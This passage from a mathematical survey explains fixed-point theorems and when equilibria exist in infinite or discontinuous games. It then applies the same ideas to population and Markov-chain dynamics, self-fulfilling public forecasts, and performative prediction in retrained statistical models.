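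Some points come close to being fixed. If the first n coordinates of x are 1/√n and the rest are 0, T moves x by only √(2/n). Casini and Goebel (2010), in *Why and How Much Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem Fails in Noncompact Setting*, give a map without even approximate fixed points. It acts on the sequences that tend to 0 and have no coordinate larger than 1 in size, with distance measured by the largest difference in any coordinate. The map

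x → (1, min(1, 2|x₁|), min(1, 2|x₂|), ...)

moves every point by more than 1/2. If it moved x by 1/2 or less, x₁ would be at least 1/2, so the second coordinate of the image would be 1, so x₂ would be at least 1/2, and so on forever. Then x would not tend to 0.

One response is to weaken the notion of convergence, so that a sequence of points in the first ball converges if each coordinate converges. The ball is then compact, but Kakutani's map is no longer continuous. The points with n coordinates equal to 1/√n tend to 0, and so do their images, but T(0) is (1, 0, 0, ...). Under a weaker notion more sequences converge, which makes compactness easier to get but continuity harder. An existence proof for an infinite game needs a notion of convergence that gives both compactness and continuity.

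### The theorems of Fan and Glicksberg

Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg independently extended Kakutani's theorem to infinite dimensions in 1952. Their result is now usually called the Kakutani–Fan–Glicksberg theorem:

> Let X be a non-empty, compact, convex set in a locally convex space, and let F be a correspondence that assigns to every point of X a non-empty, convex subset of X. If F has a closed graph, then some x in X belongs to F(x).

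A space is locally convex if every neighbourhood of a point contains a convex neighbourhood of that point. The theorem also assumes that any two different points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap. In 1930, Juliusz Schauder extended Brouwer's theorem to compact, convex sets in many infinite-dimensional spaces.

The proof by Glicksberg, in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, reduces the problem to finite dimensions.

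1. Fix a small convex neighbourhood V of zero, and call two points close if their difference is in V. Because X is compact, it contains finitely many points such that every point of X is close to one of them.
2. Let X_V be the set of all weighted averages of these points. It is a compact, convex, finite-dimensional subset of X.
3. For x in X_V, let F_V(x) be the points of X_V that are close to some point of F(x). This set is not empty, by the first step, and it is convex because V and F(x) are. Its graph is closed, so Kakutani's theorem gives a point x_V in F_V(x_V), which is close to its own image set.
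4. Let V shrink. Compactness gives the points x_V a limit x in X, and the closed graph puts x in F(x).

The first step is impossible in Kakutani's ball. The ball contains infinitely many points with one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0, and any two of them are √2 apart. No point can be within distance 1/2 of two of them, so no finite set can include a point within 1/2 of each.

### Making the set of mixed strategies compact

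To apply the theorem to a game, we have to define what it means for a sequence of mixed strategies to converge. Suppose we measure the distance between two strategies by the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. Any two different pure strategies, such as choosing 0.1 for certain and choosing 0.2 for certain, are then at distance 1. The set of mixed strategies is therefore not compact, for the same reason as the ball.

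Glicksberg instead used weak* convergence. A sequence of mixed strategies f_n converges to f in this sense if, for every continuous function φ on the set of actions, the expected value of φ under f_n tends to its expected value under f. The strategy of always choosing 1/n then converges to the strategy of always choosing 0, because φ(1/n) tends to φ(0).

With this notion, the mixed strategies over a compact set of actions form a compact set. For the interval [0, 1], we can construct the limit of a subsequence. Given any sequence of mixed strategies, we pick a subsequence along which the probability of an action of at most 1/2 converges. From it, we pick a further subsequence along which the probability of an action of at most 1/3 also converges, and continue through all the fractions in the interval. We then take the first member of the first subsequence, the second member of the second,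 and so on. Along this new sequence, the probabilities converge for every fraction. Their limits determine a mixed strategy, after a small correction where they jump.

The construction uses the compactness of the action set. Suppose a player may choose any positive integer, and take the sequence of strategies that choose 1, 2, 3 and so on with certainty. For every m, the probability of choosing an integer no greater than m tends to 0 along this sequence. A limit would therefore have to give every integer probability 0, which no strategy does.

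Continuous payoffs then make expected payoffs continuous. Suppose two players choose x and y in [0, 1], and a payoff M(x, y) is continuous. For any ε > 0, a theorem of Weierstrass gives a polynomial in x and y that is within ε of M on the whole square. The polynomial is a sum of terms c·xⁱyʲ, and since the players choose independently, the expected value of each term is c times the expected value of xⁱ times the expected value of yʲ. Both expected values converge when the strategies do, so the expected payoff converges too, even when both players' strategies change at once.

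The four checks work as in a finite game, except that a best response now exists because of compactness and continuity. Every game with finitely many players, compact sets of actions and continuous payoffs therefore has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. This includes the game in which one player wants to match the other's number in [0, 1] and the other wants to avoid a match. Payoffs need not be quasiconcave, because mixing makes each player's set of best responses convex.

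Finite grids give a second proof. On a fine enough grid, every action has a nearby grid point that gives nearly the same payoff whatever the others do. The grid game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, and this is an epsilon-equilibrium of the full game. As the grid gets finer, the weak* limit of these profiles is an equilibrium of the full game. Both proofs fail if payoffs jump. For example, if an action's payoff is 1 when it is above 0 and 0 when it is exactly 0, the actions 1/n all have payoff 1, but their limit, 0, has payoff 0.

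### Unbounded actions and truncation

Abraham Wald published a game without an equilibrium in 1945. Two players each name a positive integer, and the player with the larger number wins 1 from the other. Equal numbers are a draw. For any mixed strategy one player uses, there is a number N such that the player names a number above N with probability less than 1%. The other player can then win with probability above 99% by naming N + 1. The same argument works for every percentage below 100, so in an equilibrium both players would have to win with certainty, which is impossible. The game also has no epsilon-equilibrium for any epsilon below 1, because both players would need an expected payoff of at least 1 − epsilon, and the two payoffs sum to 0.

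Payoffs in this game are trivially continuous because no integer has other integers arbitrarily close to it, so only compactness fails. Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, cite a result of Holzman's about two-player games in which one player wins and the other loses. Such a game and all its subgames satisfy the minimax property if and only if none of the subgames is a copy of a larger-number game.

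If actions are unbounded but extreme ones are unattractive, we can truncate the set of actions:

1. Replace each player's set of actions by a compact part of it.
2. Prove that the truncated game has an equilibrium.
3. Show that no player can gain by switching from this equilibrium to an action outside the bound.

The two firms that sell at the price 1 − x − y chose outputs between 0 and 1/2. If they may instead produce any amount, the truncated game, which limits outputs to at most 1/2, still has its equilibrium at x = y = 1/3. Reducing an output x above 1/2 to 1/2 raises the first firm's profit by (x − 1/2)(x − 1/2 + y), which is positive for every y ≥ 0. The same holds for the second firm by symmetry, so neither gains by producing more than 1/2, and 1/3 each is also an equilibrium of the original game. When each player's payoff is concave in that player's own action, it is enough that the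 truncated game's equilibrium lies strictly inside the bound, because a local maximum of a concave function is a global one.

In the integer game, the third step fails. If no number may exceed 100, both players naming 100 is an equilibrium, but without the limit each would switch to 101. The same problem arises with every other bound, and the equilibria of the bounded games grow without limit as the bound rises. The third step works in an auction from *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games* (Reny 2020), where two bidders with private values between 1 and 3 submit bids between 0 and 4. An equilibrium of this auction is still an equilibrium without the cap, because winning with a bid above 4 would bring either bidder a loss.

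### A bounded game without a value

Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe showed in 1957 that a game whose payoffs jump may have no equilibrium, even when the action sets are compact. In the military version of their game, two commanders each divide one unit of troops between two battlefields. The first sends x to field A and the second sends y. Each sends the rest to field B, where the second already has an extra half unit. The larger force wins each field.

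The first commander wins A if y < x and B if y > x + 1/2, so never both. Their payoff is

K(x, y) = 1 if y < x or y > x + 1/2 (wins one field),
K(x, y) = 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2 (ties on one field and loses the other),
K(x, y) = −1 if x < y < x + 1/2 (loses both),

and the second commander's payoff is −K(x, y).

The lower value of such a game is the highest expected payoff that the first player can guarantee with a mixed strategy, and the upper value is the lowest expected payoff to which the second player can limit the first. If the game has an equilibrium, the two values are equal. Here the lower value is 1/3 and the upper value is 3/7, so the game has no equilibrium.

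The first commander can guarantee 1/3 by choosing x = 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. The expected payoff is then 2/3 against y = 0 and 1/3 against every other y. No strategy guarantees more. Let P be the probability that x is below 1/2. If P is at most 1/3, the second commander can choose y = 1. The first commander then wins a field only if x is below 1/2, so the expected payoff is at most P. If P is above 1/3, the second commander can choose a y just below 1/2 that exceeds x with probability above 1/3. The first commander loses both fields when y exceeds x and gets at most 1 otherwise, so the expected payoff is less than −1/3 + 2/3 = 1/3.

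The second commander can hold the first to 3/7 by choosing y = 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Again, no strategy does better. Let Q be the probability that y = 1 and R the probability that y < 1/2.

- If Q is at most 4/7, x = 1 gives the first commander 1 − Q, which is at least 3/7.
- If Q is above 4/7 and R is at most 1/7, x = 0 gives at least Q − R, which is more than 3/7.
- If Q is above 4/7 and R is above 1/7, the first commander picks x just below 1/2, so that y is below x with probability above 1/7. This x also wins field B against y = 1, so it wins a field with probability above 5/7 and gives more than 5/7 − 2/7 = 3/7.

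Each commander wants to be just below 1/2 but above the other. The lower and upper values differ by 2/21, which also rules out epsilon-equilibria with epsilon below 1/21. In any epsilon-equilibrium, the lower value is at most epsilon below the expected payoff and the upper value is at most epsilon above it, so the two values differ by at most 2 epsilon.

Any finite version of the game has a value, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. Aspect and Ewerhart restricted both players to the multiples of 1/n and found that the value depends on how they treated ties on field B. If n is odd, y never equals x + 1/2, so they considered several ways of putting the ties back.

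| n | Ties on field B | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Even, at least 4 | where y = x + 1/2, as in the original | 2/5 |
| Odd, at least 5 | none, because the payoffs are unchanged | 3/7 |
| Odd, at least 5 | where y is half a grid step above or below x + 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Odd, at least 5 | only where y is half a step above x + 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Odd, at least 5 | only where y is half a step below x + 1/2 | 1/2 |

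These values do not change as n grows, so a finer grid does not help. The last one is above the upper value of the original game. Moving the line of ties amounts to changing the second commander's head start slightly. The continuous game has value 1/3 for every head start between 1/2 and 1, and value 1/2 for every head start between 1/3 and 1/2, but it has no value when the head start is exactly 1/2.

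The limit of the optimal strategies is not useful either. For even n, the first commander's only optimal strategy is to choose 0 and the grid point just below 1/2 with probability 1/5 each, and 1 with probability 3/5. In the weak* limit, the middle choice becomes 1/2. Against this limit, the second commander can choose y = 1, which holds the first commander's payoff to 1/5. If the payoff were continuous, the shift from just below 1/2 to 1/2 would make no difference in the limit, but here it changes the outcome.

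### Payoffs continuous in each action separately

A payoff can be continuous in each player's action separately and still jump when several actions change together. Let u(x, y) = 2xy/(x² + y²), with u(0, 0) = 0. For any fixed y, u is continuous in x, and for any fixed x, it is continuous in y. But u = 1 whenever x = y > 0, so the payoff stays at 1 as both actions approach 0 along this line, then drops to 0 when they reach it.

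Glicksberg's proof then fails only because the best-response correspondence may not have a closed graph. With bounded payoffs of this kind, best responses still exist and form convex sets. Vieille's *On Equilibrium on the Square* (1996) constructs a two-player game with separately continuous payoffs that does not even have a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a strategy profile from a commonly known distribution and tells each player only their own part, and no player gains by disobeying. In the game of chicken, for example, a traffic light could signal one driver to swerve and the other to drive on. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the draws are independent, so Vieille's game has no Nash equilibrium.

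Separate continuity is enough for an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, by Sion's 1958 minimax theorem. *On games without approximate equilibria* (Levy, 2020) shows that Vieille's game has epsilon-equilibria for every positive epsilon, because one player has a jointly continuous payoff. More generally, a game with separately continuous payoffs has epsilon-equilibria if all players but one have jointly continuous payoffs. To prove this, we can restrict each of those players to a finite list of actions, chosen so that any other action gives them a payoff within epsilon of some listed action's, whatever the other players do. The remaining player keeps all their actions. All payoffs in this smaller game are continuous, so it has an equilibrium, and no player can gain more than epsilon by deviating from it in the original game.

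With three players, even approximate equilibria may not exist. Levy pointed out that Simon and Tomkowicz's 2018 game with private information is an example. When Levy wrote, it was still unknown whether every two-player game with bounded, separately continuous payoffs has epsilon-equilibria.

### Existence despite jumps

Many economic models have equilibria even though their payoffs jump. Suppose two firms with no costs set prices between 0 and 1. Customers buy one unit in total from the cheaper firm, or half a unit from each if the prices are equal. If both firms charge 0.6, each earns 0.3. If one firm then lowers its price to 0.59, its profit jumps to 0.59.

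In 1986, Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin gave conditions under which a mixed equilibrium exists in such games. The sets of actions are compact and convex in finite-dimensional space, payoffs are bounded, and, roughly speaking:

- The sum of all payoffs never drops at a limit.
- Payoffs jump only along finitely many lines or surfaces of a diagonal type, such as the line where the prices are equal.
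- A player who replaces an action by a random choice from a small range next to it loses almost nothing.

The pricing game meets all three. The sum of the profits is the lower price, which is continuous, and replacing a price p with a random price just below it lowers a firm's profit by at most the width of the range. Reny explains that the replacement is the key step. A player who spreads their choices over a range almost never ties, so their expected payoff varies continuously with the other players' strategies. Under these conditions, limits of equilibria on finer and finer grids are equilibria of the full game. The Sion–Wolfe game meets the first two conditions but not the third. If x = 1, the second commander gets 0 from y = 1 and −1 from any smaller y, and cannot choose a y above 1.

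Leo Simon and William Zame proposed in 1990 to let the payoffs at a jump be determined as part of the solution. The modeller specifies a set of possible payoffs for each profile of actions, such as the payoffs from every way of dividing the customers when prices are equal. If the sets of actions are compact, and these payoff sets are non-empty and convex with a compact graph, then payoffs can be chosen from them so that the game has a mixed equilibrium.

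Suppose the second firm has a cost of 1/2 per unit and the first still has none. If both charge 1/2 and share the customers, the first firm earns 1/4 and would rather undercut slightly. If the first firm gets all the customers when prices are equal, it earns 1/2 and neither firm can gain by changing its price. The Sion–Wolfe game also has an equilibrium if one side wins all ties on field B. If the second commander wins them, the value is 1/3. The first commander then plays x = 0 or 1 with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the second plays y = 1/2 or 1 with the same probabilities. If the first commander wins the ties, the value is 1/2. The theorem guarantees an equilibrium for some rule about ties, which may not be the rule in the problem at hand.

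Reny (1999), in *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria in Discontinuous Games*, keeps the payoffs as they are. A player can secure a payoff at a profile if they have an action that gives them at least that payoff even when the others deviate slightly from the profile. Suppose a sequence of profiles tends to x and the payoffs along it tend to a list α with one number per player. The game is better-reply secure if, for every such x and α where x is not an equilibrium, some player can secure strictly more at x than their number in α. Reny proved that a better-reply secure game with compact, convex sets of actions and bounded, quasiconcave payoffs has an equilibrium in pure strategies.

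In the pricing game without costs, suppose both firms charge 0.6. As prices approach this profile, payoffs can tend to (0.3, 0.3), (0.6, 0) or (0, 0.6), depending on which firm charges less along the way. In each case some firm gets 0.3 or less, and it can secure 0.5 by charging 0.5. The same argument works for any equal positive prices. If the prices are different and both positive, the firm charging more earns nothing and can secure a profit by undercutting. If only one firm charges 0, it can secure a profit by charging half the other's price. The only remaining profile, where both charge 0, is an equilibrium. The game is therefore better-reply secure, and the payoffs are quasiconcave, so the theorem applies.

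The comparison with limits of payoffs matters in Reny's auction. If both bidders bid 1 − 1/n when their value is at most 2 and 1 when it is higher, each one's expected payoff tends to 5/8 as n grows. When both always bid 1, it is only 1/2, because bidders with high values then tie with those with low values instead of beating them. A bidder who always bids 9/8 secures 3/4, more than either payoff.

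For mixed strategies, a related condition guarantees an equilibrium, and the proof is short and uses only Nash's theorem for finite games. Suppose that every profile that is not an equilibrium has a neighbourhood and a finite list of strategies for each player such that, at every profile in the neighbourhood, some player gains by switching to a strategy on their list. If the game had no equilibrium, every profile would have such a neighbourhood. The set of mixed profiles is weak* compact, so finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover it. Combining their lists gives one finite list per player, and at every profile some player gains by switching to a strategy on their list. But by Nash's theorem, the finite game in which players choose only from these lists has an equilibrium, at which no player gains by switching to a listed strategy, a contradiction.

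Better-reply security holds if every player can secure almost their current payoff at every profile (payoff security) and if, whenever one player's payoff drops at a limit, another's rises. Carmona (2003), in *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games*, uses quasiconcave games on the unit square to show that neither condition is enough alone. In one game that satisfies only the second condition, player 1's best response to y is x = 1 − y. Player 2's best response to x is y = x, except when x is strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, where it is y = x + 1/3. These never meet, so the game has no equilibrium. Meeting on y = x would require x = 1/2, which is in the exceptional range, and meeting on y = x + 1/3 would require x = 1/3, which is not. Payoff security fails because the payoffs are high only on thin lines, and a tiny deviation by the other player moves the profile off them.

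Carmona also used the Sion–Wolfe game to show that payoff security for pure strategies does not carry over to mixed ones. Each commander can secure nearly their current payoff at every pure profile, and the payoffs always sum to zero, so the second condition holds as well. If payoff security also held for mixed profiles, Reny's theorem would give a mixed equilibrium, which the game lacks. Uniform payoff security, a condition on pure strategies that Paulo Monteiro and Frank Page published in 2007, guarantees payoff security for mixed ones. It requires each action to have a single replacement that gives almost as much whatever the others do, even if they deviate slightly.

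This condition is sufficient but not necessary. *A Knife-Point Case for Sion and Wolfe's Game* (Boudreau and Schwartz, 2019) changes the Sion–Wolfe payoff at the point x = 1, y = 0 from 1 to 0. If both commanders now choose 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability, every x and every y gives an expected payoff of 1/3, so this is an equilibrium. Boudreau and Schwartz attribute its existence to uniform payoff security, but the changed game does not have that property. Only y = 1 wins both fields against every x strictly between 1/2 and 1, so its only possible replacement is itself. That replacement fails because y = 1 gives the second commander 0 at x = 1/2 but −1 when x is slightly smaller.

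## Resting states of systems that are updated repeatedly

In a system that follows x(t+1) = f(x(t)), the map f is already given, so the work in proving that a resting state exists is finding a suitable set that f maps into itself. Many systems have an uninteresting resting state, and if the set is large enough to include it, the theorem may guarantee only that one.

### Choosing the set

Let x be the size of an animal population as a share of some maximum, and let next year's size be f(x) = 3x(1 − x). For x in [0, 1], f(x) lies between 0 and 3/4, so f maps [0, 1] to itself and Brouwer's theorem gives a resting state. But f(0) = 0, so the theorem may guarantee only that an extinct population stays extinct.

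The interval [1/2, 3/4] excludes extinction (x = 0). On this interval, f decreases from f(1/2) = 3/4 to f(3/4) = 9/16, so f maps the interval into itself. Brouwer's theorem therefore gives a resting state with a living population between 1/2 and 3/4. Dividing x = 3x(1 − x) by x gives 1 = 3(1 − x), so x = 2/3.

The right end, 3/4, is the maximum of f. The left end could be any positive number a up to 9/16, even 0.01. The graph of f is an arch, so its lowest value on [a, 3/4] is either f(a) or f(3/4) = 9/16. Both are at least a, since f(a) ≥ a for every a up to 2/3. A left end near 0 works because small populations nearly triple each year. If next year's size were x(1 − x)/2 instead, every positive population would shrink, so no closed interval of positive numbers would map into itself, and extinction would be the only resting state.

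With two variables, the method is the same. Let x and y be the shares of people in two towns who have an infection. Each week half of the infected recover in the first town and a quarter in the second, and in both towns a healthy person catches the infection with probability (x + y)/2. The new shares are

x′ = x/2 + (1 − x)(x + y)/2,
y′ = 3y/4 + (1 − y)(x + y)/2.

If nobody is infected, nobody ever will be, so (0, 0) is a resting state. To look for another, take the square in which x and y both lie between 0.1 and 1. The new shares cannot exceed 1. The new x is smallest when y = 0.1, and its graph as a function of x is then an arch, so it is lowest at x = 0.1 or x = 1, where it equals 0.14 and 0.5. In the same way, the new y is at least 0.165. The square therefore maps into itself, and the infection has a resting state in which it persists in both towns. (It is at about x = 0.56 and y = 0.72.)

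### Markov chains

A Markov chain moves at random among states, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Suppose a machine that works today has probability 0.9 of working tomorrow, and a broken one has probability 0.4. Each row of the table of transition probabilities sums to 1.

| | Works tomorrow | Broken tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| **Works today** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Broken today** | 0.4 | 0.6 |

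The machine itself never comes to rest, because it keeps breaking down and coming back into service. But the probability that it works can stay the same from day to day. If it works today with probability p, it works tomorrow with probability

0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p,

which equals p only at p = 0.8. The resting distribution is therefore (0.8, 0.2).

Every Markov chain with finitely many states has a resting distribution. The distributions form a simplex, and each step of the chain maps this simplex to itself. The map is continuous because the new probabilities are weighted sums of the old ones, so Brouwer's theorem applies. With infinitely many states the simplex is no longer compact, and the result can fail. For example, a chain on the positive integers that always moves from n to n + 1 has no resting distribution. Nothing enters state 1, so a resting distribution would have to give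 it probability 0. State 2 receives only what was in state 1, so its probability would also be 0, and the same holds for every later state, so the probabilities could not sum to 1.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees a resting distribution for chains that behave very differently. If the machine never changes its state, every distribution is a resting distribution. If it switches every day, p becomes 1 − p and the only resting distribution is (1/2, 1/2), but starting from p = 1, p alternates between 1 and 0 forever. In the original example, starting from p = 1, p becomes 0.9, 0.85, 0.825 and so on, and its distance to the resting value of 0.8 halves every day.

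### Banach's contraction theorem

Stefan Banach published a theorem in 1922 that explains the halving:

> Let X be a non-empty complete metric space, and let f be a map from X to itself. Suppose there is a number k below 1 such that, for all x and y in X, the distance between f(x) and f(y) is at most k times the distance between x and y. Then f has exactly one fixed point, and repeatedly applying f from any starting point converges to it.

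A set is complete if every sequence whose points get arbitrarily close to one another converges to a point of the set. In finite-dimensional space, the complete sets are those that contain all their boundary points. A map is a contraction if there is a constant k < 1 such that the distance between the images of any two points is at most k times the distance between the points.

The proof constructs the fixed point by applying f repeatedly from any starting point. If the first step has length D, the second is at most kD long, the third at most k²D, and so on. After n steps, the remaining steps add up to at most kⁿD/(1 − k), which tends to 0, so the sequence converges. Its limit is a fixed point because f is continuous. There cannot be two fixed points, because f would have to both shrink the distance between them and leave it unchanged.

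| | Brouwer | Banach |
|---|---|---|
| Set | compact and convex, in finite dimensions | complete, of any shape and dimension |
| Map | continuous | a contraction |
| Fixed points | at least one | exactly one |
| Repeated updating | may never settle | converges from everywhere |
| Distance left after n steps | no bound | at most kⁿ/(1 − k) times the first step |

Neither Brouwer's theorem nor the contraction mapping theorem is a special case of the other. The map x/2 + 1 on the half-line from 0 upwards is a contraction with k = 1/2 and the fixed point 2, but Brouwer's theorem does not apply because the half-line is not compact. Brouwer's theorem does apply to the population map 3x(1 − x) on [1/2, 3/4], which is not a contraction because its slope reaches −1.5 there. At the resting state, 2/3, the slope is exactly −1. A population that starts at 0.6 approaches 2/3 but is still about 0.02 away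 after 100 years.

The factor k must be the same for all pairs of points. On the half-line, the map x + 1/(x + 1) brings any two points closer together, but the shrinking becomes negligible for large x. The map moves every point to the right, so it has no fixed point.

For a Markov chain, the table of probabilities can show directly that the map is a contraction. Let m be the sum of the columns' smallest entries. Each row consists of these smallest entries plus a remainder that sums to 1 − m. The smallest entries contribute the same amount to tomorrow's distribution whatever today's is, so any difference between two distributions passes on only through the remainders. Each update therefore reduces the difference, measured by the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities, to at most 1 − m times its size. For the machine, m = 0.4 + 0.1, so k = 1/2. For the machine that switches every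 day, m = 0, so this bound does not show that the map is a contraction.

Lloyd Shapley used a contraction in 1953 to prove that stochastic games, which take place over many periods, have equilibria. In the problems that follow, the map often contracts only when people react weakly to a prediction.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast can make itself false. If drivers hear that the bridge will be crowded, they take the tunnel, and the bridge is empty. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible for this reason. In 1954, Herbert Simon used Brouwer's theorem to answer this argument for elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani did the same for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*.

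Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's argument can be reduced to one equation, p = R(P), where P is the published forecast of a price, p is the price that results, and R describes how people react. If R is continuous and all its values lie between two numbers a and b, it maps [a, b] to itself. Some forecast P* then satisfies R(P*) = P*, and so comes true after everyone has reacted to it.

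Suppose farmers who expect the price P bring P/2 tonnes of grain to market, and a supply of q tonnes sells at 12 − q. If the farmers fully believe a forecast of P, the price is 12 − P/2, so a forecast of 10 leads to a price of 7, while a forecast of 8 is accurate. If they trust the forecast only halfway and expect the average of P and last year's price of 10, the price is 9.5 − P/4, and the accurate forecast is 7.6. Palacio-Vera stresses this dependence on belief. To find the accurate forecast P*, forecasters must know the whole function R from forecasts to prices, including how far people believe them, so an accurate forecast may exist without anyone knowing it.

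There may also be several accurate forecasts. In a bank run, depositors withdraw their money if they expect others to do so, so the forecast that nobody will withdraw comes true, and so does the forecast that everyone will. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers" and those who do the opposite, such as drivers who avoid a road when they expect a jam, "hermits". In a group of trackers, the main obstacle to a correct public forecast is the forecaster's credibility. If there are enough hermits and people learn from their forecasting errors, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecasters don't know how many people believe them.

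Suppose a published election forecast gives candidate A a share P of the vote, and some of A's supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so that A's actual share is 0.8 − 0.4P. A forecast of 60% then leads to a result of 56%, and the accurate forecast is 4/7, or about 57%.

The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected to Simon's use of continuous variables because votes come in whole numbers. Whole numbers can indeed rule out an exactly correct forecast. Suppose there are 101 voters, and a forecast of n votes for A always leads to 101 − n. Then no whole-number forecast is correct, but a forecast of 50 leads to 51, which is wrong by only one vote. In general, if a continuous function R stays within δ of the true outcome for every forecast, a forecast P* with P* = R(P*) is wrong by at most δ.

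This repair fails if a small change in the forecast moves a large block of voters. If A gets 60% after any forecast up to 50% and 40% after any higher one, every forecast is wrong by at least 10 points. Whether real voters react continuously is an empirical question. Aubert also objected that mathematics alone cannot establish even what is possible in society. This is right to the extent that Brouwer's theorem guarantees an accurate forecast only if voters react continuously. Simon returned to the question in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

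A forecast that draws on data can fail for another reason. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in markets with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. For example, suppose a forecaster knows tomorrow's weather and the traders do not. If the traders learn the weather, the price is 5 whether it is wet or dry. If they do not, it is 4 in dry weather and 6 in wet weather. Forecasting 4 or 6 according to the weather would reveal it and make the price 5, while always forecasting 5 would leave the traders uninformed and the price at 4 or 6.

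- If the forecaster publishes different prices for wet and dry weather, the traders can infer the weather. The price is then always 5, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong.
- If the forecaster publishes the same price for both, the traders learn nothing. The price is then 4 or 6, so again at least one forecast is wrong.

Any difference between the two forecasts reveals the weather, so the price jumps when that difference reaches zero. If wet and dry weather are equally likely, a forecaster who ignores the weather can correctly announce that 4 and 6 are equally likely.

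### Models that change their own data

Many forecasts come from statistical models that organisations refit when the data change. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. The paper describes a model by its parameters, a list of numbers θ, and writes D(θ) for the distribution of the data that results from using the model θ. A loss function measures how badly a model predicts a data point. A model θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on data from D(θ).

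Let G(θ) be the best model for the data from D(θ). Retraining replaces θ with G(θ), so the stable models are the fixed points of G. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is easy to check, because one only has to retrain the model on its own data and see whether it changes. Performative optimality is harder to check. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on its own data, so one has to compare all models.

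In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a person has a feature X that is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts an event with probability 1/2 + θX. With example numbers, the true probability is 1/2 + 0.2X + 0.2θX, where the last term is the effect of the prediction. Retraining under squared loss replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ, so the stable model is θ = 0.25, with an average loss of 0.1875. The optimal model is θ = 1/3, with a loss of about 0.183. It overstates how much the probability varies with X, but it also moves the true probabilities further from 1/2, which makes the events easier to predict.

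Perdomo and colleagues use Banach's theorem to prove that retraining converges. Three numbers matter:

- ε limits how strongly the data react. If the model moves by a distance s, the distribution of the data moves by at most εs. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one has to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- β limits how strongly the loss reacts to the data. If a data point moves by s, the slope of the loss (with respect to the model) changes by at most βs.
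- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. Its slope rises by at least γ for each unit of distance between models.

If the model moves by s, the slope of the average loss changes by at most βεs. Because the loss has curvature at least γ, the best model then moves by at most βεs/γ. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

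A stable model can also exist when ρ is 1 or more, although retraining may not converge to it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding one can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Perdomo and colleagues prove existence with Kakutani's theorem, using the same checks as for games with a continuous range of actions. The set of models must be compact and convex, and the loss must be continuous, and convex in θ. Berge's theorem again gives the closed graph.

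Berge's theorem requires the average loss to vary continuously with the model in use. Perdomo and colleagues infer this from a continuous loss and a finite ε, but the conditions they state are not quite enough if the data are unbounded. Suppose a model θ in [0, 1] produces the data point y = 1/θ with probability θ² and y = 0 otherwise. The distribution changes gradually, with ε = 3, because large values are rare. But the average of y² is 1 for every θ above 0 and 0 at θ = 0. If the loss of a model φ is φ²/2 − φ(1 − y²), the best model is 1 for the data from θ = 0 and 0 for the data from any other θ, so no model is stable. The theorem holds if all data points lie in one bounded set.

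The set of models must also be bounded. In another of their examples, the model predicts θ and the outcome is always 1 + θ. Retraining replaces θ with θ + 1, so no model is stable. If we allow only models up to 10, the model θ = 10 becomes stable, because the outcome is then 11 and no allowed model predicts a closer value. This model is stable only because of the bound, so, as with truncated games, one has to check that the bound did not create the fixed point.

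### A treatment threshold

Organisations often act on a prediction only when it passes a threshold, so the data change abruptly when the prediction crosses it. Suppose all patients in a hospital are alike and doctors treat those whose predicted risk exceeds 1/2. A patient falls ill (outcome 1) without treatment and stays well (outcome 0) with it. The model gives everyone the same risk θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error.

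If θ is above 1/2, the doctors treat everyone, all outcomes are 0, and the best prediction, G(θ), would have been 0. If θ is at most 1/2, they treat nobody, all outcomes are 1, and G(θ) is 1. So no prediction is stable, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. As with the town that switches between bridge and tunnel, filling in the gap at 1/2 does not help, because a prediction of exactly 1/2 leaves everyone untreated.

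Every single prediction is also far from stable. A prediction θ has a loss of θ² if it is above 1/2 and (1 − θ)² otherwise. Both losses are at least 1/4, whereas the best prediction for the same data has a loss of 0.

Now let the hospital use two models. For each patient a coin toss decides whether the predicted risk is 1/2 or 1/2 + e, where e is a small positive number. Patients with the prediction 1/2 get no treatment and fall ill, at a loss of 1/4. Those with the prediction 1/2 + e get treatment and stay well, at a loss of (1/2 + e)². The average loss is

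1/4 + e/2 + e²/2.

Half of the outcomes are 1 and half are 0, so the best single prediction for these data is 1/2, with a loss of 1/4. No single model would have beaten the mixture by more than e/2 + e²/2, which is about 0.005 for e = 0.01. The hospital can get as close to stability as it likes by choosing a small enough e.

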